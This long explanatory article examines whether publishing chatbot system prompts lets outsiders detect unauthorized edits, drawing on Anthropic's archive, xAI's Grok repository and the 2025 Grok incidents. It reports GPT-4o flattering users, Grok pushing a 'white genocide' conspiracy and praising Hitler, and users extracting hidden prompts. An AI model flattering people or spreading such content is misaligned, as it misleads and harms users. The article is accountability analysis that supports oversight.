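# Publishing system prompts as an outside check on unauthorized changes to AI chatbots

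## What is a system prompt, and who can change it?

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's messages each time a chatbot's software calls its language model. It contains instructions in ordinary language, including the chatbot's name, the tone it should take, the subjects it should refuse, and facts such as the date. Most users never see it. Every conversation in a product starts with the same text, so an employee who changes one sentence can change the answers that everyone gets.

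Most developers keep system prompts confidential, according to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), a study of what users think of them. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published the prompts of its chat apps since August 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after it blamed an unauthorized edit for the chatbot's posts about "white genocide" in South Africa. Publication lets people outside a company compare the prompt with the chatbot's behaviour. Whether it also lets them detect tampering depends on how a prompt works and who can change it.

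### How the text reaches the model

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, describes two stages of training. Pre-training on a huge body of text produces a model that can continue any passage, and fine-tuning on examples laid out as messages then enables it to hold a conversation. Ordinary use does not change the weights. The model takes in a text and computes a continuation one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

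A chat works the same way. Software joins the system prompt and the user's message into one sequence, with special markers to show where each begins and ends. In one of Hugging Face's examples, the system prompt is an instruction to reply in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model continues the sequence with an answer, in pirate talk, that helicopters are flying machines and not food. The pirate style comes from the system prompt, while the information about helicopters comes from the model's weights.

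Commercial products send more than two pieces. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published the exact input format for its gpt-oss models. The input starts with a short header that gives the model's identity, the date its knowledge ends, the current date and a setting for how long it should reason. The instructions that people usually call the system prompt come next, followed by descriptions of any tools the model may use and then the user's message. When the user writes again, the software sends the earlier messages along with the new one, so a changed instruction can take effect mid-conversation.

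The difference between prompt and weights is easiest to see when the weights hold nothing on a subject. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with American export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. The training data of another model, Claude Opus 5, end before those events, so Anthropic put a notice about the suspension in that model's system prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page, reproduces the notice in English. If an employee deleted the notice, a user who asked about the suspension with web search turned off would get an answer with no basis in fact, even though the model's weights had not changed.

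Users can also give standing instructions. In Claude's apps, a person can store preferences about tone and format and choose a writing style. These settings affect only that person's conversations, and they rank below the system prompt. Neumann, Pi and Singh give the example of a system prompt that forbids copyrighted content and a user who asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi rescuing Princess Peach, in which case the model should refuse. OpenAI's format ranks the header first, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's message and tool results.

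Chatbots learn this ranking in training, and they can fail to follow it. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers on instructions of this kind and found contradictory claims about how well they work. Some report fewer unsafe outputs when a prompt states explicit values, while others report that models remain unsafe for certain uses despite explicit safety directives. Someone who reads a system prompt therefore still has to check whether the chatbot does what the developer asked.

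Other companies also build products on these models. Their software calls a model through an API, an interface that the developer offers for this purpose, and they write their own system prompts. Anthropic notes in *System prompts*, the index page of its archive, that updates to the prompts of its apps do not apply to the API. Who can change a system prompt therefore depends on the product. Anthropic's employees can edit the prompt in Claude's app, but if a bank runs a help desk on Claude, the bank's employees edit the help desk's prompt. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh call the resulting layers of instructions a "prompt stack" and point out that the parties who write them cannot see all of one another's instructions.

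### Templates, published prompts and running prompts

Developers often store a system prompt as a prompt template, that is, with blanks that software fills in for each conversation. An invented company with a chatbot called Fern might keep these three lines:

```
You are Fern, a chatbot made by Example Labs. Today is {date}.
The user has asked for {length} answers.
Give the main positions on disputed political questions.
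```

On 7 October 2026, for a user who has chosen short answers, the software would turn them into this:

```
You are Fern, a chatbot made by Example Labs. Today is 7 October 2026.
The user has asked for short answers.
Give the main positions on disputed political questions.
```

Real templates look much the same. The prompt that Anthropic published for Claude 4, which Simon Willison annotated on his blog, has a blank for the date. Some templates also contain text that appears only under certain conditions. xAI keeps its Grok prompts on the code-hosting site GitHub as files in Jinja, a template language. If the copy in Volcengine's *Grok 和 Claude 的 prompt 提示词学习*, a repost on a Chinese site for developers, is faithful, the Grok 3 template included some lines only when search or memory was on, and used "tap" or "click" depending on the user's device.

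The published prompt is the text a developer releases as its system prompt. The running prompt is the complete text the model receives in a given conversation, with everything filled in. Even if Example Labs published its template honestly, no conversation with Fern would run on those exact words.

### The path of an edit

To change a system prompt, an employee edits the template file and submits the new version. If the company treats prompts as it treats code, a colleague reviews and approves the change. Staff may then run the model with the new prompt on fixed sets of test tasks, known as evaluations or evals, and compare the scores with the old ones. The company then deploys the new file to its servers, either for all users at once or for a small share of them at first. From then on, the software puts the new text in front of incoming messages, and the model gives different answers even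 though its weights haven't changed.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes an edit to the system prompt of Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers. The newest model at the time, Opus 4.7, tended to write at length, so staff added a 22-word line to the prompt, among other remedies. The line limited text between tool uses to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Staff tested it for several weeks, saw no drop in the evaluations they ran, and shipped it with the model on 16 April. While investigating complaints about the tool's quality that had begun in early March for unrelated reasons, they removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with this line in place, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

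Companies may choose to test a new system prompt for weeks, but they can change one much faster, as an episode at OpenAI in April 2025 shows. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the chatbot flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The fault was in the model's weights. To produce such an update, OpenAI fine-tunes a pre-trained model on examples of ideal answers, then runs reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training shifts the weights towards answers that score well. It then runs evaluations, hands-on trials by experts, safety tests and an experiment on a small number of users. The faulty update rolled out on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it pushed a new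 system prompt to soften the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

Those 24 hours included no training because the previous model already existed. A corrected model would have needed the whole sequence again, including the computing time and staff. The prompt edit needed only some new sentences. It reached users before OpenAI replaced the model, but it only partly fixed the problem.

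A prompt is easy to tamper with for the same reason it is easy to repair. Neumann, Pi and Singh note that a text edit can change a prompt instantly, while changes to code or weights have to go through deployment or retraining. They reproduce several revisions that xAI made to one of Grok's prompts within one week of July 2025. A prompt can technically be changed without review or testing, which happen because a company's rules, or the software that enforces those rules, require them.

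An unauthorized change is an edit to a deployed system by someone who has access to it but lacks the approval the developer's rules require. The term excludes hackers who break in from outside, and users who talk a chatbot into bad behaviour, since they edit nothing. xAI claimed such a case in May 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said someone had circumvented its code review for prompt changes. The company also promised further checks on what its employees could modify.

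A change is unauthorized if it wasn't approved, whatever its effect. The line that made Claude Code worse was authorized. An employee at Example Labs who corrected a spelling mistake in Fern's prompt without the required review would have made an unauthorized change, though nobody would have noticed. The model processes approved and unapproved lines in the same way, so the chatbot's answers don't show whether a line was approved.

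### Four things an outsider might want to learn

If a chatbot's answers shift overnight, a journalist, regulator or attentive user trying to find out why might ask what its instructions were at a given time, whether they changed, whether anything else changed, and who made and approved the change. A developer can answer one of these questions without answering the others.

To know what the instructions were at a given time, an outsider needs the text, the product it applied to and a fairly exact hour. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, put the edit to Grok at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. If a published prompt has only a date, readers can't tell whether its wording was in force before or after an edit made partway through that day. They also need to know the product because a company may run several prompts at once. For current Claude models, Anthropic publishes one version, which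 it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions it does not publish.

Comparing two dated copies of a system prompt shows which lines someone added or removed between those dates, but it misses any change that someone reversed before the second copy. The cap on Claude Code's answers, for example, lasted four days. Someone who saved the prompt on 15 April and again on 21 April 2026 would have had two copies without the cap and no reason to suspect it had existed.

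It is much harder to establish that nothing else changed, because that is a claim about every other part of the system. The cap was one of three faults that Anthropic traced that spring, and the other two lay outside the prompt. On 4 March staff lowered the model's default reasoning effort. On 26 March they shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful. Each fault affected a different share of the traffic on a different schedule. Together they looked like a general decline, which the company's own staff could not reproduce at first. An outsider with a perfect record of the system prompt would have found the line added in April and might well have blamed it for complaints that began in March.

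The OpenAI case is worse for such a reader because the cause was in the model's weights, and the only prompt edit that OpenAI describes was the fix. A reader of the prompt's history would have seen a change after the trouble started and could have mistaken it for the cause. The model that answers can also vary from one question to the next. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 includes a notice that some questions sent to another model, Fable 5, go to Opus 5 instead for safety reasons.

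Readers cannot tell from a prompt's wording who changed it or who approved the change. The same sentence could come from an employee who evaded review, a manager who followed every step, or an executive who overruled the reviewers. The evidence is in the company's login records and approval logs, and in its staff's memories. Who approved the change affects what the company is to blame for. If one employee acted alone, the company is at fault for weak access controls. If a manager approved the line, the company chose what its chatbot would tell people, and it has an obvious motive to blame a lone employee.

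## Which developers publish their system prompts?

Two large AI companies have published the system prompts of their chatbots. Anthropic keeps an archive on its documentation site and was still adding to it in November 2026. xAI uses a public GitHub repository, which keeps a dated record of each change, but by late September 2026 it had not updated the repository for ten months. OpenAI, Google and Meta publish nothing comparable for their chat products.

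### Anthropic's archive

Anthropic opened its archive of system prompts on 26 August 2024 with those of Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Willison noted in *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024) that all three were dated 12 July 2024. Readers therefore can't tell from the dates when Anthropic posted an entry, and they have only the company's word that a prompt was in use from the day given.

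Alex Albert, then Anthropic's head of developer relations, announced the archive in a post on X, writing that the company would "log changes we make to the default system prompts" for its website and mobile apps. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models' behavior* reported that no AI provider had done this before, and took the promise to mean updates with each major release. Albert's words could also mean that Anthropic would log every change. He gave no deadline for posting changes.

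The archive now covers chat on the web, in the desktop apps and on phones. It does not cover the API, Claude Code or Claude Cowork (a tool for office work). Even a daily reader of the archive would therefore have missed the short-lived cap on Claude Code's answers.

Each entry in the archive gives a date and the full text of a prompt. When Anthropic changes the prompt of a released model, it can add a new entry to that model's page and keep the old one below it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of AI companies, reports one version each for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in the summer of 2025 and three each by November. Willison (2025) recorded that Anthropic added a passage to the prompts of two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on 19 November 2025. Under this passage, Claude need not apologize to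 users who insult it and can insist on "kindness and dignity". The same passage was in the prompt of Opus 4.5, a newer model.

Anthropic's page for Claude Opus 5 shows how much a reader can learn by comparing entries. By November 2026 it had three, dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November. The October text, dated four days before the American midterm elections, added rules on children's medicine doses, a paragraph asking for plainer writing, and instructions to treat politicians of every party alike. The November text added guidance on helping users decide how to vote. Claude may name a candidate who fits their views but may not fill out a ballot for them.

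The archive also shows smaller edits. In July and October, the prompt described another model, Claude Fable, as having extra safety measures for biology, cybersecurity and "LLM R&D" (research and development on language models). In November, Anthropic removed "LLM R&D" from the list and replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2. The newer model may have different safeguards, or someone may have shortened the sentence. The archive records the wording and date but not the reasons for the change.

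The page also has an unexplained gap. The July entry listed Fable 5 among the most recent models. Fable 5.1 was out by the start of September, yet Anthropic has no entry for Opus 5 between 24 July and 30 October. Either the prompt in use had an outdated product list for about two months, or Anthropic changed it without logging it. The list was probably just outdated, since that does little harm. But a reader who wants to know the model's instructions on, say, 1 October has to assume that the log is complete.

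### Who would notice a change to an old entry?

The archive is a set of documentation pages, which show only their current text. If Anthropic changed a sentence in an entry dated 2024, the page would show the changed sentence under the old date, and a new reader would have no reason to doubt it.

Publishing prompts in a GitHub repository makes it harder for the owner to change an old version unnoticed. Git, the program on which GitHub runs, computes an identifier for each commit, or saved version, from the contents of the files, the date, the message and the identifier of the previous commit. Changing an old version therefore changes its identifier and those of all later commits. The owner can still do this, but anyone who copied the repository earlier can compare identifiers and see that the history no longer matches.

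In April 2026, Willison turned Anthropic's system prompt pages into a git repository. *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (2026) explains that he had Claude Code split the archive into a file for each model and model family, then create a series of commits with "fake commit dates" taken from the entries. Readers can step through the versions and see when a given line first appeared. Willison used the repository to write *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026). He found, among other changes, that Anthropic had added a section on disordered eating and dropped a line saying that Donald Trump is president, presumably because the newer model's training data covered it.

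Willison built a better version that September, which he describes in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). A job runs automatically once a day, and an OpenAI model summarizes each change. He chose OpenAI's model partly because it was cheap, but mainly because he doesn't trust Claude to summarize its own system prompts, since they might affect its opinions. Having every prompt in one place also lets him check claims about all of them. When Fable 5.1's prompt directed users to three outside websites with information on drug safety, he searched all the prompts with a script and found that no earlier Claude prompt on record had linked to a site Anthropic didn't run.

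Willison's repository is weaker evidence about past prompts than it looks, because it contains the text that Anthropic displayed in April 2026. If the company had rewritten a 2024 entry in 2025, Willison would have copied the rewritten text and dated the commit 2024. Git's identifiers would then protect the rewritten text rather than the original. The invented dates also show that anyone making a commit can choose its date, including in xAI's repository.

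From April 2026 on, his copies are a useful check because Anthropic doesn't control them. Whether anyone would notice an alteration depends on how the daily job works. If it only looks for new entries, a change to an old one could go unnoticed for months. If it rebuilds the whole history from Anthropic's pages, it could replace the old text with the new, and someone would need an earlier copy of the repository to see the difference.

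Anthropic used to keep all the prompts in its archive on a single page. It later split them into an index and a page per model, which Willison discovered only when he happened to look on 2 September 2026. In late October Anthropic described the system prompt on the index page as a single text, but by late November it had added a statement that it publishes only one of several versions. This matters to anyone relying on the archive, but the index has no date and no earlier versions for comparison, so a reader can't tell from it whether Anthropic had just begun to use several versions or had just decided to mention them.

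In a November 2025 post, Willison recorded an addition to Haiku 4.5's prompt dated 19 November. In a September 2026 post, he described the Haiku 4.5 page as having the original prompt of 15 October 2025 and an update of 18 January 2026, but did not mention the November addition. He may have skipped it because he was giving an example, not a full list. But if Anthropic removed or merged the November entry before April, his repository would not show it, and his blog post would be the best evidence that the entry existed.

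### xAI's repository

When xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, it said it would post them on GitHub from then on, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a news report from that month reposted by TechYes. The Future of Life Institute says xAI committed to updating them regularly.

The first files covered the Grok 3 chat assistant, a research feature called DeepSearch, the "Grok Explain" button on the social network X, and the Grok bot that replies to posts there. By November 2025, according to the institute's list, xAI had added Grok 4 and the text that it inserts ahead of other companies' instructions when they call Grok through the API. xAI's repository was broader than Anthropic's archive in this respect, because the archive has no equivalent of the API file.

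Because xAI's files are templates, readers can see which lines depend on a setting. Anthropic posts finished text with little more than a blank for the date and time, so readers can't see what a different setting would add or remove. xAI also released its files under the GNU Affero General Public License, which lets anyone reuse them as long as they share their own changes on the same terms. In September 2026 GitHub listed 500 forks of the repository, which are copies held under other users' accounts. If xAI rewrote an old commit, the owner of an older fork could show the change.

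This protection covers only what xAI chooses to upload. In July 2025 the company blamed more offensive posts on instructions that had never appeared in the repository. Willison concluded that the "current manual process" was inadequate and urged xAI to update the repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. With manual updates, someone has to remember to copy the new text to GitHub, and an employee who evades review to change the running prompt has no reason to do so. Automatic updates would have copied the edit even if the employee wanted to hide it.

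xAI's updates became rare after that summer. In early November 2025 the xAI account on GitHub showed 2 September as the date of the last change to the prompts. The next came on 18 November, one day after the date of xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), a report on the safety tests of a new model. The timing suggests that the update was for Grok 4.1, though the date alone doesn't establish it. In the model card xAI said that it had tested the model "with our production system prompt", so outsiders who want to repeat those tests need that prompt as well.

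On 23 September 2026 the repository was still dated 18 November 2025. xAI had changed other repositories on the same account that month, including the code that selects posts for X's main feed. It had also released several newer versions of Grok. xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0*, a page that includes company news, mentions Grok 4.6 in items from early September. A company is unlikely to use the same prompts through several new models, so xAI has most likely stopped uploading them. Its description of the repository hasn't changed, and a visitor who doesn't check the date could mistake old prompts for current ones. In May 2026 SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks GitHub projects, wrongly described the repository as "actively updated", although the same page listed the last commit as six months old.

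The company's name has also changed. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, according to *Grok (xAI)*, a reference page on systems-analysis.ru. The GitHub account is now named "SpaceXAI Org", but its address still contains "xai-org", and Grok's documentation continued to use the xAI name after the purchase.

These dates help explain why sources disagree. In May 2025 reporters counted xAI and Anthropic among the few major AI companies that had made their prompts public. In April 2026 Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products. He knew about xAI's repository, having criticized it the previous summer, but he didn't say why he left it out. He may not count xAI as a major lab, or he may have discounted the repository because xAI hadn't updated it for five months. His statement was probably right about the prompts in use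 at the time.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found "no transparency on system prompts for frontier systems" at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and reached the same conclusion about the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Willison's remark the following April is consistent with that finding. The institute did not assess the French developer Mistral.

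The verdicts apply only to chatbots. OpenAI, Google and Mistral publish the prompts of their open-source coding tools, and xAI released one of its own in 2026, but these are separate products with their own instructions. The prompt of OpenAI's coding tool, for example, is not a reliable guide to ChatGPT's instructions.

| Developer | Products covered | Dated history | Who updates it | Latest entry |
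|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude chat on web, desktop and mobile | Yes, as dated entries on documentation pages; no public record of edits to old entries | Anthropic; Willison keeps an independent copy | 9 November 2026 or later |
| xAI | Grok 3 and Grok 4 chat, DeepSearch, Grok Explain, the Grok bot on X, text added to API calls | Yes, as commits on GitHub | xAI, by hand | 18 November 2025, as of 23 September 2026 |
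| OpenAI | None for ChatGPT | No | Nobody | None |
| Google | None for the Gemini app | No | Nobody | None |
| Meta | None for its chatbot | No | Nobody | None |
| Mistral | None known for its chatbot | None known | Nobody known | None known |

When a company doesn't publish its system prompts, outsiders depend on leaked ones, which users extract from the running product. In April 2026, the public collection *System Prompts Leaks* included prompts for a ChatGPT model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.2, which xAI released after last updating its own repository.

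Some developers do little to prevent such leaks. Igor Babuschkin of xAI once wrote, in a post he later deleted, that the company left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it asked of Grok. In July 2025 Willison asked ChatGPT for the prompt of a new study feature in several ways and got the same text each time, which convinced him it was real. A developer that tolerates leaks still hasn't confirmed the text or said when it took effect. If two leaked copies differ, the developer may have edited the prompt, the users may have had different settings, or the model may have reproduced its instructions inaccurately.

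## What did the published prompts show in the 2025 Grok incidents?

Three times in 2025, xAI blamed Grok's instructions for embarrassing answers. In February it had not published any prompts, but users got Grok to reveal the line at issue. In response to an edit in May, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. When Grok praised Hitler on X in July, outsiders could consult a published prompt, but it lacked a line that xAI later blamed.

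### February: a line that users extracted

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, and Musk promoted it as a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. Within days it was naming Donald Trump first when users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, and calling Musk the biggest source of misinformation. As The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) recounts, the company stopped the death-penalty answers by adding a line to the prompt that kept Grok off the subject.

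That weekend users noticed that Grok's answers about misinformation had changed too. Some had switched on "Think", a setting that displays the model's reasoning. The reasoning included an instruction to "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation," according to MacRumors' *Grok AI Caught Hiding 'Misinformation' References to Musk and Trump* (2025). Another user told Grok to print the instructions behind its answer, according to Jackson's *Grok AI Blocks Responses Claiming Trump and Musk "Spread Misinformation"* (2025).

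Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and head of engineering, confirmed that the line was real. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, he said that a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. He added that Musk was not involved and that staff reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out.

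In The Decoder's version, reviewers reportedly missed the change before a larger update went live. Both versions may describe the same event, but the fault lies with an employee who evaded review in one and with the reviewers in the other. xAI released no record of the edit, so outsiders couldn't tell which had happened.

Babuschkin also treated the episode as an argument for openness. He wrote, "The system is working as it should," and was glad that xAI kept its prompts open. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* preserves Babuschkin's deleted post about leaving the prompts unprotected, a reply in which he told a critic to make less of one employee's change.

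He had a point, since users found the line and got it removed over a weekend with no inside help. But xAI had not published its prompts, which were open only in the sense that Grok would usually recite them when asked. The prompt even contained an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin said was meant to keep Grok from pasting its instructions into ordinary answers. Users also had to suspect something before they would ask for the prompt.

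xAI stood behind the line on the death penalty and disowned the line on misinformation, although both steered Grok away from answers that embarrassed Musk or Trump. Their wording alone wouldn't have shown which one the company had approved.

In April The Decoder asked Grok 2 and Grok 3 the misinformation question again. Neither model named Musk or Trump any longer, even when the question was rephrased. *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that xAI maintained it hadn't changed the prompt, and suggests that the company may have fine-tuned the model or adjusted its output in some other way. A dated series of prompts would have let outsiders check xAI's claim and, if it was true, look elsewhere for the cause. When someone asked xAI to be open about its other means of control too, Babuschkin answered "Good point".

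### May: an edit that outsiders never saw

On 13 May 2025 Musk shared a post claiming that rows of white crosses in South Africa each stood for a murdered white farmer. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* reports that when users asked Grok whether this was true, it replied that the crosses commemorate farmers of any race. The next day Grok began to bring up "white genocide", the conspiracy theory that white people are being killed because of their race, in answers to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions questions about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. When users objected, Grok apologized and then brought up South Africa again.

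When people asked Grok what had happened, its answers conflicted. It told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea. Before the company had commented, Nolan and Smith (2025) reported in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* that Grok had told others its "creators at xAI" had instructed it to do so. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article on deeplearning.ai, quotes one version of Grok's account, in which the prompt told it to treat the genocide as real and to "ensure this perspective is reflected in your responses, even if the query is unrelated". The article warns that Grok is not a reliable reporter because language models often make things up.

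In February Grok's account of its instructions was right, but people knew this only because Babuschkin confirmed it. In May xAI confirmed an edit but did not disclose its wording. The quoted line fits the replies very well, though a model might also invent such a line when explaining its own odd behaviour.

xAI commented late on Thursday 15 May, nearly two days after the edit, as Cheddar noted. By then Grok's replies on the subject had largely disappeared from X. The company said that the change, made at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May to the prompt of the bot that replies on X, "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke its policies. It gave the time as "PST", although California was on daylight time in May, so even this unusually exact record is uncertain by an hour.

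The company also didn't name anyone. In the part of its statement that describes the edit, it didn't say that an employee was responsible, only that an "unauthorized modification" had got around its code review. Many news reports, including Newsday's, said that an employee had made the change. Gizmodo noticed the omission and guessed that Musk was responsible, but admitted it had no proof.

xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could "give feedback to every prompt change that we make to Grok". It would add checks so that employees couldn't edit a prompt without review, and it would set up a team, on duty day and night, to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed. Outsiders couldn't inspect the new checks or the monitoring team, so publication was the only promise whose fulfilment they could follow directly.

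xAI began publishing Grok's prompts only after it had restored the earlier one, so the repository does not include the edit that led xAI to create it. The Decoder reproduces a text, shared by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, that Grok output as its temporary prompt, but xAI never published its own copy for comparison.

The missing text also mattered on 15 May, when Grok expressed scepticism about the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, saying that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI attributed this to the same unauthorized change. The Decoder considers that possible, since the edit reportedly included an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives" in general.

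But xAI had approved a milder instruction of the same kind. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that an update around May warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. If that line was already in place on 15 May, the approved prompt could have contributed to the Holocaust answer. To find out, someone would have to ask Grok the same question with and without the unauthorized edit, but outsiders had no confirmed copy of it.

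### July: published lines and unpublished lines

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence since 2016 had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. The company then changed Grok's instructions repeatedly over ten days. The table lists the main changes as xAI and the press described them, with times in Pacific time.

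| Date | What xAI did | In the published prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid well-supported "politically incorrect" claims | Yes |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | Released a code change that brought old instructions back into use on X | No, for at least one of the lines |
| 8 July, by 6:50 p.m. | Removed the "politically incorrect" line | Yes |
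| 11 July | Told Grok not to trust secondary sources such as the mainstream media blindly | Yes |
| 15 July | Told Grok 4 to form its views independently of Musk and xAI; again allowed "politically incorrect" answers in the public version on X | Yes |

Outsiders used the repository before Grok's "MechaHitler" posts became widely known. On the morning of 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported complaints that Grok had moved to the right. It had told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Lucas Hansen, a programmer and co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, attributed the shift to the new lines in the prompt. This was roughly the kind of public scrutiny xAI had invited in May.

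Hansen dated the change to Monday 7 July, while Michigan Public dated it to Sunday. The repository can show when xAI uploaded the new text, but xAI updated the files by hand, so users may have started getting answers based on it at a different time.

The New York Times later tested how the prompts affected Grok's answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters called Grok through its API with the system prompts xAI had used at various dates and asked it 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the 16 May prompt wouldn't answer "without neutral statistics". With the July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

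By 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A version for businesses that runs without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. If the Times used the same model throughout, the prompts are the most likely cause of the differences, which strongly supports Hansen's explanation of the political shift. The experiment is weaker evidence about the bot on X, which also reads the posts in the thread where it replies. It also could cover only the instructions available to the reporters.

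Later on 8 July Grok praised Hitler, made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". Outsiders again looked to the repository. The Decoder noted that the posts had followed an update telling Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI removed that line the same evening. Peters reported for The Verge at 9:50 p.m. Eastern time, in *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise*, that the line was gone. By then Grok was answering only with images. Because of the timing, the published line looked like the cause, and xAI's staff may well have suspected it too.

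xAI's public explanation changed over the following days. In its first statement, which PBS quotes, the company wrote about improving the model's training and did not mention instructions. On 9 July Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Late on 11 July xAI posted a detailed account, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of it.

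According to that account, an update on 7 July to "an upstream code path", meaning code that runs before the model and prepares its input, had brought back deprecated instructions that affected how the bot interpreted posts on X. xAI's staff removed parts of the instructions to see how the answers changed, and identified three lines as responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to "Reflect that in your response". The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

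xAI's explanation of the mechanism is plausible. A bot that must match the tone of a thread will tend to agree with whoever is already posting there, and an instruction to be engaging gives it a further reason not to refuse. The company didn't publish the results of its ablations, however, so readers can't see how much each line contributed or whether the "politically incorrect" line made things worse.

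Willison compared xAI's account with the GitHub repository and found that the line about not being afraid to offend did not appear in any published version of the prompts. He made no claim about the other two lines. By xAI's account, then, the prompt running on 8 July contained an instruction that outsiders could not have found on GitHub. A careful reader of the published prompts would have blamed the wrong line or, at best, identified only part of the cause.

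xAI did not necessarily hide the line. Programmers call something "deprecated" when it still exists but should no longer be used. If staff retired the instructions before May 2025, the lines would be missing from a history that began that month, and xAI could have honestly published its current prompt while the old text was still running on its servers. Alternatively, instructions for reading posts may always have been stored in code outside the published files, which would mean the repository was incomplete from the start. xAI's account fits both explanations.

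xAI removed from Grok 3's prompt the line that outsiders blamed, which allowed well-supported "politically incorrect" claims. On 11 July the prompt of the newly released Grok 4 still allowed such claims, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The Times reported that xAI restored the line to the public version on 15 July. xAI evidently didn't consider the line dangerous by itself. It may still have mattered on 8 July in combination with the instruction to match the tone of the thread, but only the unpublished ablations could show whether it did.

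The safeguards xAI had promised in May worked poorly in July. The stricter review was meant to stop employees from editing the prompt on their own, but the July text arrived through a change to other code, and this time xAI blamed a faulty update, not a person. As for monitoring, xAI said that staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and that the update was live for 16 hours before they disabled the bot. The update had gone live at 11 p.m. the night before, so the bot kept posting until about 3 p.m., at least three hours after staff noticed the problem.

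Willison also reported what looked like a retreat from Babuschkin's principle that users should see the prompt. Someone with access to Grok 4 Heavy, which then cost $300 a month, had asked for its system prompt, and Grok replied that it couldn't show it. Willison later added two harmless explanations. The interface may have failed to display the prompt's formatting tags, or Grok may have searched the web and found the prompt of the regular Grok 4. He could not tell which was right, and xAI's published files didn't settle the question.

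### Grok 4 and the changes of 15 July

Publication worked better in a dispute about Grok 4 that same week. Users found that the model often searched for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. The Decoder describes a test in which Willison asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Its reasoning log showed that it had searched Musk's posts on the subject.

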